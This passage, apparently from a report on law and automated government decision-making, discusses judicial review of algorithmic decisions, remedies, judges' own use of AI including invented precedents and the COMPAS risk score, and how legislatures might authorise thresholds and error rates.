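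A *court-appointed expert* helps when the records exist but the parties cannot agree on what they mean, or when one party cannot afford to have them analysed. In a case that the Sofia District Court decided in March 2025, a customer blamed his bank's weak security for his losses in a phishing fraud. The court examined the bank's logs, the text messages it had sent and the order of the customer's actions, and appointed a technical expert to explain how the payments had gone through (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026, *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings*). Such an appointment spares a claimant the cost of hiring an expert to challenge the bank's specialists. But judges may find it hard to disagree with their own expert, and an expert who sees only the records that one party has selected can be misled by them, as anyone else could.

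For a fraud tool, the sensible order is to make the agency disclose its counts for each group, shift the burden of proof to the agency if the gap between groups is too large to be chance, and appoint an expert if the agency's explanation depends on how the model works. The Gothenburg case needed only the expert, who could have used the code and a map to tell the judges whether the program accounted for the river.

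## What judicial review can and cannot do

An expert with a map can help only if a court agrees to examine the decision. A public body facing judicial review may argue that its computer produced nothing a court can review. Judges in Australia and New Zealand have considered versions of this argument and tended towards opposite conclusions.

### A letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent Pintarich a letter that Celantano had not read. The letter said that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this figure included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and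 paid on time. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not decide again.

The taxpayer lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, and the majority agreed that it naturally meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed he had no power to cancel so much. Nobody else had considered it either, so there was no decision.

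Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown an official letter by pointing to what its officer was thinking, just as it should not if the officer had dictated a letter and signed the typist's faulty version without reading it. He added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers can decide without any human thought. The majority expected such mix-ups to be rare, but Kerr doubted this. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

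The ruling is narrow. Pintarich wanted to hold the tax office to a favourable letter, and the judges considered whether a decision existed, not which decisions a court may review. The majority also accepted that its test might not suit every issue. Unless a statute treats a computer's decision as an official's, as some Australian statutes do, a refusal that a program issues on its own would fail the first half of the test, and the agency could deny having decided anything. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* calls the tax office's continued reliance on the two-part test troubling.

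### A criminal record with the wrong dates

In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked New Zealand's Ministry of Justice for a report of his convictions. The dates were wrong because the software replaced each conviction date with the sentencing date. Yorston believed somebody had falsified his record and applied for judicial review. The High Court held there was nothing to review, since producing the report was "essentially mechanical".

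New Zealand's Court of Appeal disagreed in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026). It said that producing the reports was an exercise of government power that "must be amenable to review", because the ministry ran the system and was ultimately responsible for its accuracy, and police and judges used its data every day. The court thought the proper question was how far review should go, but left that for another case.

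Yorston lost anyway. The ministry had corrected the dates by then, so there was no live dispute left to resolve and the appeal was moot. The judges also found an administrative error rather than deliberate falsification. He tried once more, but in July 2026 the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused to hear the case (*Yorston v Attorney-General*).

*Automation under review*, a commentary by the law firm Simpson Grierson, points out that the Court of Appeal did not finally decide whether the reports were reviewable, because it did not need to. The Supreme Court nevertheless described the ruling as a finding that they were. Even if the Court of Appeal's remarks do not bind later judges, a New Zealand agency will now struggle to argue that automating a process puts it beyond review. New Zealand's approach suits automation better than Australia's because it depends on who controls the system rather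 than on what an official was thinking.

### Matching the grounds to the failures

Once a court accepts a claim, the claimant must show that the public body broke a recognised rule. English lawyers usually sort these breaches into illegality, irrationality and unfair procedure.

Courts can use the ground of illegality when a program applies the wrong legal test, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did. The ground also covers officials who consider something irrelevant. In *Venables* (1997), the House of Lords ruled against a Home Secretary who had considered newspaper campaigns when he set the minimum time that two children convicted of murder would spend in custody. A risk score could lead to a similar error if it gave Mrs Hale 12 points for moving house and officials refused her grant partly for that reason. It is difficult to find out which factors a learned model used. Sales suggests that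 judges ask whether each input has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, and what it leaves out.

A public body's action is irrational in law if no reasonable public body could have acted that way. Danielle Johnson, a British school worker, claimed universal credit, which a computer calculates from the wages a claimant receives in a fixed monthly period. Her period ended close to her payday. When payday fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, so the program counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next. Her income fluctuated, and she lost part of an allowance that lets some claimants keep more of their earnings. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the program had followed the regulations, but that no reasonable minister would have left the problem unsolved. The government then changed the regulations.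 The judges stressed how specific the problem was, and people who seek judicial review on this ground rarely win.

The rules on fair procedure address secrecy. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary must tell life prisoners the gist of the case against them before deciding how long they should serve. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024) says judges should enforce this duty when officials use software. If the agency warned Mrs Hale before stopping her money that an irregular payment counted against her, she could send proof that the payment was arrears.

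Some failures fit none of these grounds well. Suppose a program misreads 3% of scanned forms, roughly at random. Each person it wrongly refuses may have a claim, but it is hard to argue that a 3% error rate makes the system itself unlawful. In *A*, a 2021 case about police guidance on disclosing sex offenders' convictions, the UK Supreme Court declined to ask whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. The law has no measure of what is unacceptable, and judges are badly placed to do the statistics. A claimant must instead show that the policy cannot operate lawfully, or that it will plainly lead officials to treat a material and identifiable number of cases unlawfully. Random misreading probably would not meet that test, but Mrs Hale's four-week average might, because anyone can see in advance that it will wrongly refuse pensioners with irregular payments.

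A language model may also recommend paying a claim one day and refusing it the next, given the same file. In *Gallaher* (2018), the Supreme Court said that equal treatment was desirable but not a separate ground of review. If the facts could reasonably support either answer, a claimant who was refused would have to persuade a judge that it was irrational to leave the result to chance.

Judicial review is also poorly suited to correcting plain factual mistakes, such as recording Mrs Hale's £400 twice. English judges sometimes intervene when officials have overlooked an established fact, but they normally leave factual disputes to an appeal.

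### Testing the Law Commission's doubts

As background to its doubts about judicial review in England and Wales, the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) explains that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and that basic questions remain open, such as whether a public body may use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory duty. It does not say which features of judicial review cause the problems, but the likely ones are timing, cost, standing, deference and sparse records.

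Judicial review usually comes late. Claimants in England and Wales must apply promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim arose. Someone may not learn by then that software was involved, and discrimination may become visible only after thousands of decisions, though judges can extend the deadline. The Administrative Court, which hears these claims, also has no formal procedure for examining claims that involve the same algorithm together. This matters more for a learned model that goes wrong in different ways for different people than for a fixed rule, where a ruling on one claim can expose a fault that affects everyone, as Johnson's case did.

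Cost is a more serious obstacle. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, and Pintarich had to pay the tax office's appeal costs. No sensible person would take that risk over a £300 grant without financial help. Closer scrutiny of software would add to the expense, since it would require experts and perhaps their cross-examination.

*Standing*, the right to bring a claim, is fairly easy to establish in England. A claimant needs only a sufficient interest in the matter, and judges often accept that campaign groups have one. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged a Home Office tool that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. The Home Office dropped the tool before the hearing, which gave the group what it wanted but left no judgment for other claimants to rely on.

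Judges may also defer to the government on technical matters. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) finds that British judges did so often during the Covid-19 pandemic and rarely examined the software behind policies. One case concerned grants for self-employed people, which the government based on their average profits over up to three years. Women who had taken maternity leave in those years got less. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2021 that this put them at a disadvantage, but found it justified because the government had needed a simple scheme it could run quickly on existing tax data. That reasoning was sensible in an emergency, but almost any agency can say that a simpler program is quicker.

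Judges need not defer on technical questions. They examined technical evidence closely in *Bridges*, the South Wales facial recognition case, and in the litigation over the Post Office's Horizon system. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think judges can learn what they need to know about software, and that the greater problem may be that nobody gives them the information.

The ordinary procedure does little to solve that problem. Judges usually work from written statements, and rarely hear experts or order the government to hand over documents. They rely instead on the *duty of candour*, which requires a public body to explain the relevant facts fully, including those that harm its case. The duty works only if officials know the facts and tell the truth. When migrants who had crossed the Channel in small boats challenged the seizure of their phones, the Home Office at first wrongly denied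 having a policy of taking them, and in 2022 the High Court found that it had breached its duty. An official who has bought a model from a supplier might not know how it works, and so give a wrong account in good faith.

The Law Commission's doubts therefore apply most strongly to learned models and small claims. Judicial review has sometimes worked well for a fixed rule that affects many people, once somebody could afford to bring a case.

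The Commission plans to identify the main systems in use and the legal barriers they face, then work on solutions with particular departments. It may recommend a general statute, changes to the law in particular areas, or only a guide to good practice. The New Zealand Law Commission expected to begin a parallel review, with a similar remit, around the middle of 2026. Mark Hickford, the New Zealand commission's president, worries about inconsistent and poor practice between departments, but also about "unnecessary risk aversion" that discourages innovation. So both reviews are meant to help governments automate lawfully as well as to protect the people affected.

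### Lord Sales's proposals

Sales would keep judicial review but adapt its procedure. He wants the duty of candour to apply before a claim begins. To get a judge's permission to proceed, a claimant must show an arguable case, which is difficult if only the department knows how its software works. English judges have disagreed about when the duty starts. In 2022 the High Court accepted that the duty covers letters exchanged before a claim, but in 2023 it said the duty usually starts when a judge grants permission.

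He also proposes that judges extend the three-month limit more readily and hear more expert evidence. If the code is commercially sensitive, they could restrict it to a confidentiality ring, a small group of named lawyers and experts. Courts could pick pilot cases to resolve a problem that many claimants share. If there are signs of a systemic fault, the department would have to explain how the system works and what results it produces, beyond the claimant's own case.

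Sales made a bolder suggestion in his 2024 paper. If a public body cannot explain how its system works, he wrote, judges may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to take it again. That would strongly discourage departments from using models they do not understand. It could also overturn a decision that was right on the facts and the law, though often the only consequence would be that an official had to reconsider it. His lecture to government lawyers the following year left the presumption out. Neither the paper nor the lecture is a judgment, so no court has to follow them.

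Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would strengthen the duty of candour with *algorithmic audits*, which examine a system's code and data and how people use it. An audit of Mrs Hale's program could run a sample of old claims through it, check the results against the Act, and measure how often caseworkers corrected them. The judge would then have evidence about thousands of pensioners instead of one, and technical experts could help interpret it.

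They concede that such audits are still uncommon, and that departments may resist disclosure by citing national security or the risk that fraudsters will learn to evade the system. Candour requires a department to disclose what it knows, but probably does not require it to commission new tests. A department that had never audited its program could answer every question honestly and still have almost nothing to tell the judge. The proposal therefore depends on someone requiring the audit earlier. The two authors separately argue for compulsory assessments before a system comes into use.

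### The same case in different countries

A comparative study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* (2026) asked experts from many legal systems about invented cases. The experts agreed that people can challenge an automated decision in the usual ways, but their answers differed on what a challenger could find out and achieve. For example, a campaign group investigating the fraud detector in one case would probably learn more in Austria than in France. A formal right to go to court is therefore a poor guide to how well a country protects people from bad software, which depends more on its rules on evidence and remedies.

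### What a judge can order

A claimant who proves that a decision was unlawful still needs a useful remedy. These are the main ones in England and Wales, applied to Mrs Hale's four-week average:

| Remedy | What the judge does | What Mrs Hale would get |
|---|---|---|
| Quashing order | Cancels the decision | Her refusal has no effect, and the agency must decide again |
| Declaration | States the legal position | An official ruling that the four-week average is unlawful |
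| Injunction | Orders the agency to do something or to stop | A ban on using the four-week average, with penalties for disobedience |
| Repayment | Orders the agency to return money it took unlawfully | Nothing, because the agency withheld a grant rather than taking her money |

Winning a judicial review does not guarantee a remedy. Judges have some discretion over remedies, and since 2015 they have normally had to refuse one if the result would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. If Mrs Hale's yearly average had also been above £230, she could prove that the four-week rule was unlawful and still get no remedy. English law also does not award compensation just because a decision was unlawful, so she would need a separate claim, for example for negligence or a breach of her human rights. Courts elsewhere can also grant a remedy without ordering payment, as in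 the US humanities grants ruling.

Even a successful claim may correct one record and leave the system unchanged. New Zealand's ministry responded to Yorston's complaint by deleting the column of conviction dates from his report and promising him a tailor-made version if he needed another. When the High Court heard the case, the ministry was still considering the underlying fault in the software. The Court of Appeal was concerned that two kinds of report from the same system contained errors, since judges use one of them for sentencing every day. But nobody had argued the point and the government's lawyer could not explain the errors, so the court did not pursue it. Yorston's claim was moot because his own record was correct, regardless of any errors in other people's records.

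An order that covers the whole system raises the question of what to do about past decisions. Sales quotes earlier judges who insisted that public bodies must obey the law even if chaos results. But he struggles to find a case in which a judge granted a remedy while expecting chaos, and he knows of several in which the likely disruption helped persuade the judge to refuse one. He suggests orders that give an agency time to repair an expensive and generally effective system instead of scrapping it. A 2022 Act already lets judges in England and Wales delay a quashing order or limit its retrospective effect.

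How disruptive a remedy would be depends on the software. If the agency wrongly refused 6,000 pensioners because its software used the four-week average, it would owe them £1.8 million, but it could rerun their claims without waiting for anyone to sue. A judge should be sceptical if that agency argues that a remedy would cause administrative chaos. The argument is more convincing where caseworkers relied on a language model's summaries, because somebody might have to reread every file.

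### When the courts were part of the problem

All these proposals assume that judges with the right evidence and powers will protect people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents could take the tax authority to court, but for years many of them lost.

The highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, read the legislation to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill were entitled to no allowance, and that the authority had to reclaim everything. For example, a mother who received €9,000 towards a bill of €12,000, but could prove that the nursery had received only €11,800, would have had to repay the whole €9,000. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the allowance should reflect the costs parents had actually paid. On a simple proportional calculation, the same mother would keep €8,850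 and repay €150.

After a parliamentary inquiry criticised the administrative courts in December 2020, they examined their own part in the scandal. In October 2021 the district courts acknowledged that they had followed the strict approach for too long. The next month the Council of State's judges accepted that they should have abandoned it sooner. The parliamentary inquiry had also found that the tax authority did not always give judges the complete file.

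The risk model helped to decide which parents officials checked, but the main fault was the judges' reading of the legislation, which made a small gap in a parent's paperwork ruinous. More technical evidence would not have cured that fault, because the judges did not need to understand an algorithm to see how their reading harmed families. A mistaken precedent also repeats an error much as faulty code does, since lower courts tend to apply it until a higher court changes it.

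In February 2022, the Dutch Council of State announced, in a case about the closure of a home where police had found drugs, that judges would look more closely at whether a decision's harm is out of proportion to its purpose. This gives claimants a better argument when officials have a choice. It helps less when an Act of parliament dictates the result, because judges are barred by the constitution from striking down an Act as unconstitutional.

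## When judges use AI

Computers played no part in the Dutch judges' misreading of the childcare legislation. But judges in many countries now use AI in their own work, and it can mislead them when they are supposed to be correcting other people's mistakes.

If an agency's program wrongly refuses Mrs Hale's grant, she can appeal to a tribunal. If the tribunal's own software then makes a mistake, she can appeal again, but the next judge may use the same software, and eventually there is no higher court. She has few other options. To protect judges' independence, the GDPR stops data protection regulators from supervising courts' judicial work, and in England people generally can't sue a judge over a ruling. Judges also deliberate in private, so she may never learn that AI played a part.

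Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, points out that courts both use AI and decide how others may use it. A judge who relies on a chatbot's summaries may be slow to see the problem when a caseworker does the same.

### What judges use it for

At the clerical end, software schedules hearings, transcribes speech and translates documents. Someone can usually check this work, though a transcript that changed Mrs Hale's "arrears" to "earnings" could still lose her the case. In legal research, a judge might use a program to find earlier rulings on whether arrears count as income, and it might miss the important one or invent one. Drafting is riskier because a judge who starts from the program's draft may adopt a conclusion she would not have reached herself. If she has already decided the appeal, she can check whether the draft gives her reasons. A risk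 score predicts what a person will do, such as commit another crime, and at the far end a program decides the case.

Gentile mentions an English judge who used ChatGPT for a legal summary and called it "jolly useful". In 2023 a Colombian judge included his exchanges with ChatGPT in a ruling on a child's right to health, so the parties could at least see what he had asked. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Lopes, 2025) cites a UNESCO survey in which 44% of people working in justice systems, a group that includes lawyers as well as judges, used such tools.

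### Precedents that did not exist

In July 2026 India's Supreme Court set aside two rulings because of precedents that AI had made up. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had applied to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loan. A tribunal cited six judgments when it rejected Essel's objections. Three of them did not exist, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained*, and the others were different cases or did not contain the principles the tribunal took from them. The bank said it had cited none of the six, so they apparently came from the tribunal's own research. An appeal tribunal upheld the ruling without noticing the errors.

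In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India supported AI as an aid but insisted that humans keep "total and absolute control over adjudication". The court did not decide that the bank was wrong, and the tribunal must reconsider the bank's application on the merits (SCC Online, 2026).

In July 2025, two US federal judges retracted rulings after lawyers in the cases spotted mistakes. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a ruling that contained invented quotations, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named people who had nothing to do with the case. They later told a senator that Neals's intern had used ChatGPT and Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

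Anyone can expose an invented precedent by looking it up. Finding that a ruling misrepresents a real judgment takes longer, because someone has to read the judgment. The Indian case shows that an appeal does not guarantee either check.

### Loomis and the secret score

A fault in a risk score is much harder to find. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

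Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. The program uses a defendant's criminal record and an interview to compare him with other offenders, and rates his risk from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales. The report said that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

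Northpointe treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information, as due process requires. He also argued that a sentence should be fitted to the individual rather than based on a score that describes a group.

Loomis lost in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Wisconsin judges reasoned that he could see the scores and check the 21 answers listed with them, including the number of times police had arrested him. But correct answers do not show that the program weighed them sensibly. The secrecy also hampered the judges, because when Loomis complained that COMPAS took his sex into account, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. The judges allowed COMPAS to consider sex because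 they thought this made its predictions more accurate.

The Loomis ruling lets judges consider a COMPAS score, but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. These limits are still hard to reconcile with the case, because the judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and the alternative for Loomis was prison.

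Any report with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings to the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies question whether they rate minority offenders too high. The warnings also state that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe designed it for the corrections department rather than for sentencing.

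A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the warnings would not make judges sceptical enough. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white defendants, an analysis that Northpointe disputed. The warning says only that studies have "raised questions", so a judge who reads it can't tell how much to discount a score. Judges also cannot evaluate a formula they have not seen. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, admitted that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. People also tend to anchor on a number even if they know it is weak evidence. The comment suggested excluding secret tools, or restricting them until there was more research.

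### What judges do with the scores

Later studies suggest that judges do not simply obey risk scores. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge deciding on bail saw a score from a tool whose formula is public in about half the cases, chosen at random. The scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behaviour. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial and found that the tool's recommendations had not made the decisions more accurate, and that following the tool alone would have made them worse.

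Risk scores had more influence in Virginia, where Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied what happened after the state introduced them in felony sentencing. Sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many judges also consider them less to blame, which a risk score does not measure.

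Scores can also change how judges see other facts. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges an invented drug case and varied whether the defendant was poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment lowered the share of judges who would jail the better-off defendant from about 60% to 44%, but raised it for the poor one from 46% to 61%. Perhaps the assessment led judges to see poverty as a sign of danger rather than a reason for sympathy. Judges may decide differently in real cases.

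Judges can be inconsistent without scores. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In cases matched for similarity, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time. Different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, so whether a defendant went free depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty.

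The study also found decisions that no simple formula could predict, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers checked a sample of these decisions against the hearing records. Every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A program that used only the database would have missed those details. Lopes objects to replacing biased judges with AI because its errors can be harder to detect and can affect far more people.

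### Pasquale's case for a human judge

The American law professor Frank Pasquale does not think better predictions would settle whether AI should replace human judges. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), he argues that in all but the most trivial or routine disputes with the government, due process includes a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human, an explanation and an appeal. He knew of no final court that had ruled on whether the judge must be human, but he thinks the case law assumes a human judge.

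He draws on what Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson call role-reversibility. In a democracy, the person who judges could have been the person being judged, and is subject to the same laws. A judge knows what it would mean to lose her liberty or income, while a program has neither. On this view, the human judge matters even if she is no more accurate than a program.

Aziz Huq's general case against a right to a human decision depends largely on whether people decide better than machines. Pasquale's argument does not depend on that comparison, but it has another weakness, which is that a judge who has never been poor or in prison may understand a defendant's position only in theory, and a judge with no time may not consider it at all. Pasquale describes a member of a US immigration appeals board who decided more than 50 cases in a day, at about ten minutes each, a practice a federal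 court accepted in 2003. He contrasts this with an Australian ruling against a minister who spent 43 minutes on two cases with more than 700 pages of material. He warns that if human judges stop thinking about their cases, it becomes hard to explain why software should not replace them.

Pasquale also believes that people should not be able to waive this right. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a program end their benefits without appeal. Someone in urgent need may accept without thinking about the future. Once most people have accepted, officials may wonder what the others have to hide, so refusing also puts a claimant at a disadvantage.

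### A small claim and a two-year wait

Suppose Mrs Hale pays a heating engineer £1,200 for a repair that doesn't work, and he won't refund her. The local court has a two-year wait for a judge. It also offers a program that will read both sides' documents and rule tomorrow, if both agree to use it.

Pasquale's core argument does not cover this case, because neither side is the government. Mrs Hale and the engineer could lawfully settle for any sum, let a friend decide or toss a coin, so it would be odd if they could not use a program. Nobody's liberty is at stake either, since the dispute is about a boiler.

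His worry about people in need still applies. Suppose Mrs Hale is in the right, and a judge would rule for her 95% of the time and the program 85%. On average she would get £1,140 from the judge in two years, or £1,020 from the program now. She does better with the program if waiting costs her more than about 5.7% a year, as it probably does if she put the repair on a credit card. The engineer does better with the program if his money earns less than that, as it might in a savings account. So both may agree to use the program because she is short of cash and he isn't, even though it is more likely than a judge to reject her good case.

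The bargain can be fairer than that, since both sides also avoid two years of worry and the cost of a hearing. Refusing it on her behalf would leave her with the credit card debt. They should be allowed to agree, with safeguards. They should consent only after the dispute arises, so that the engineer can't put the program in his standard contract. The court should publish how often the program's rulings differ from judges', and no judge should hold it against anyone who refuses the program. The loser should be able to go to a judge, but only after paying. Otherwise he could appeal just to delay payment for two years.

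The government is responsible for how long people wait for a judge. If nearly everyone with a small claim agrees to an automated ruling, ministers will have less reason to hire judges, and the people who refuse may wait even longer. A government that offers automated rulings should therefore have to keep the wait for a judge within a fixed limit.

### What current rules allow

The EU's AI Act would treat the program as high-risk. That category covers systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Their suppliers will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, although these duties do not apply yet. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside the category. A recital states that a human must make the final decision. Because the category depends on a system's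 intended purpose, it is less clear how the Act applies when a judge uses a general chatbot.

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published non-binding guidelines for courts in December 2025. It advises judges to check AI output and not to let it replace their own reasoning, and it asks courts to assess AI systems before adopting them.

India's proposals are more specific. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) were open for comment until July and were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). They would ban risk scores in court, including for bail and for judging whether a witness is credible. They would also ban unexplainable systems that could materially affect someone's rights. Both rules would exclude COMPAS. By contrast, the Wisconsin judges noted that Kentucky requires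 sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment.

The Indian draft would allow AI for uses including transcription, translation and legal research, subject to approval, and a court that refuses a tool would have to give written reasons. Drafting judgments is not on the list of permitted uses and would need separate approval. Officers who use AI would be solely accountable for their decisions and could not blame the software for an invented precedent. Yet an officer could skip checking the output by recording a reason, which is a strange exception after the Essel case.

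China gives AI a larger role. According to Gentile, it has used "smart courts" for small civil claims since 2019, and they have reportedly helped reduce the backlog. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges and lets users decline AI's help. The guidance also encourages courts to use AI to review evidence, find similar cases, draft documents and warn when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. Such warnings might help in Harris County, where similar defendants got different results from different magistrates. But they would also have flagged any Dutch judge who departed from the harsh childcare rulings before 2019.

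## How legislatures authorise and scrutinise AI

Judges can check a program only against existing law. If Mrs Hale's Act had itself set a four-week averaging period, an English court would have had to apply it, however many pensioners lost their grants. Legislatures decide what the rule should be, and on democratic grounds they should arguably also decide some things that agencies now leave to programmers.

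The argument starts from the idea that rules binding people need the approval of a body those people elected. An automated system has a target (what it looks for), a threshold (the score at which something happens to a person) and an error rate its owner tolerates. These choices determine who gets a grant and who gets investigated, much as a written rule would, so an elected body should approve them.

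### Whether a threshold is a rule

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and teachers predicted their pupils' grades instead. The education minister told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual's algorithm relied partly on each school's past results to do this, and it lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades. It favoured pupils at private schools and held down results at state schools, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days.

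As a whole, the teachers' predictions were well above earlier results, so any algorithm that met the minister's target would have had to lower many of them. Ofqual consulted the public on its method and received more than 12,000 responses, but the minister set the target in a letter, and Parliament never voted on it.

Thresholds involve the same kind of choice. With a fraud-score cut-off of 70, the agency held 1,200 false claims and 3,920 honest ones. Suppose that with a cut-off of 80 it would have held 900 false claims and 980 honest ones. The lower cut-off catches 300 more false claims but also stops payments to 2,940 more honest people, nearly ten for each extra false claim. Whether that ratio is acceptable is not a statistical question.

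The cut-off is less like a rule when little depends on the score. If the agency used the score only to decide which files to open first, and kept paying everyone in the meantime, setting the cut-off would be closer to a staffing decision.

### Delegation, expertise and speed

Legislatures routinely delegate the power to make binding rules, so the principle that elected bodies must approve such rules should not be read to cover every one. UK ministers make far more law through statutory instruments, which are rules made under powers in an Act, than Parliament makes through Acts, and the House of Commons has not rejected a statutory instrument since 1979. Germany's Constitutional Court requires parliament to settle the essential questions itself where fundamental rights are at stake, but allows it to delegate the rest.

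But delegated rules still rest on a statute that defines the power, and ministers normally have to publish them and put most of the important ones before Parliament. The agency's cut-off of 70 went through none of these steps. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think the code behind government decisions can reasonably be called a form of law, and complain that it gets far less scrutiny than other law. Delegation is a good reason to let the agency choose its cut-off, but only within limits.

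Few legislators could read the code of an agency's risk model, and by the time they had debated one version, the agency might be using another. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were considering the bill.

A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by setting the system's purposes, its limits and the errors it may make, and leaving the code to the agency. Mrs Hale's Act could let the agency hold a payment because of a score, but for no more than 14 days, and only if at least 40% of the claims it holds turn out to be false. A cut-off of 70 would break the 40% rule, because only 23% of the held claims are false, while a cut-off of 80 would meet it, because 48% are. The agency could retrain its model every month without going back to Parliament, as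 long as it kept meeting the 40% rule and published the results.

The US Congress already sets tolerances of roughly this kind. Under a 2025 law, states with high payment error rates in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from the 2028 fiscal year. The error rate covers people who receive the wrong amount, while wrongful refusals are measured separately and carry no such penalty. A state that wants to lower its rate may therefore demand more paperwork and turn away people who qualify.

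Legislators have to choose carefully which of an AI tool's mistakes to count. A single error rate for the whole population could hide that a tool makes most of its mistakes about one ethnic group. Courts can still set aside legislation that authorises a system, as a Dutch court did with the SyRI legislation that parliament had approved.

### Permissions that expire, and local votes

A statute can grant permission for a limited time, through a *sunset clause*. In May 2023 France authorised software that analyses live camera footage at large events, with the 2024 Paris Olympics in mind. The law banned facial recognition, required an independent evaluation and set an expiry date of 31 March 2025, all without members of parliament needing to examine the code. A decree listed what the software could look for, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a dangerous crowd.

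The evaluators found that the software worked fairly well for some tasks, such as spotting people in a closed area, and badly for others, such as spotting fires. Parliament voted to extend the trial anyway, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the transport security bill that contained it. An expiry date forces a government to seek renewal, but legislators can still grant it without taking the evidence seriously.

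Some American cities let local politicians decide which surveillance technology city departments may use. In 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, and to require its own approval for other surveillance technology. In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the approval requirement, letting the police use new technology for up to a year before they bring a policy to the board. Anyone who supports democratic authorisation has to accept that result too, although a majority may be voting for surveillance that falls mainly on other people.

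### Canada's questionnaire

An *impact assessment* is a documented examination of a system's likely effects on people, made before anyone uses it. Canada's federal government requires one for automated decisions. The standard form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about what the department has done to reduce them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the requirement also applies to systems that merely support an official's decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the requirement by having an official take a real part in the decision, although doing so could take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

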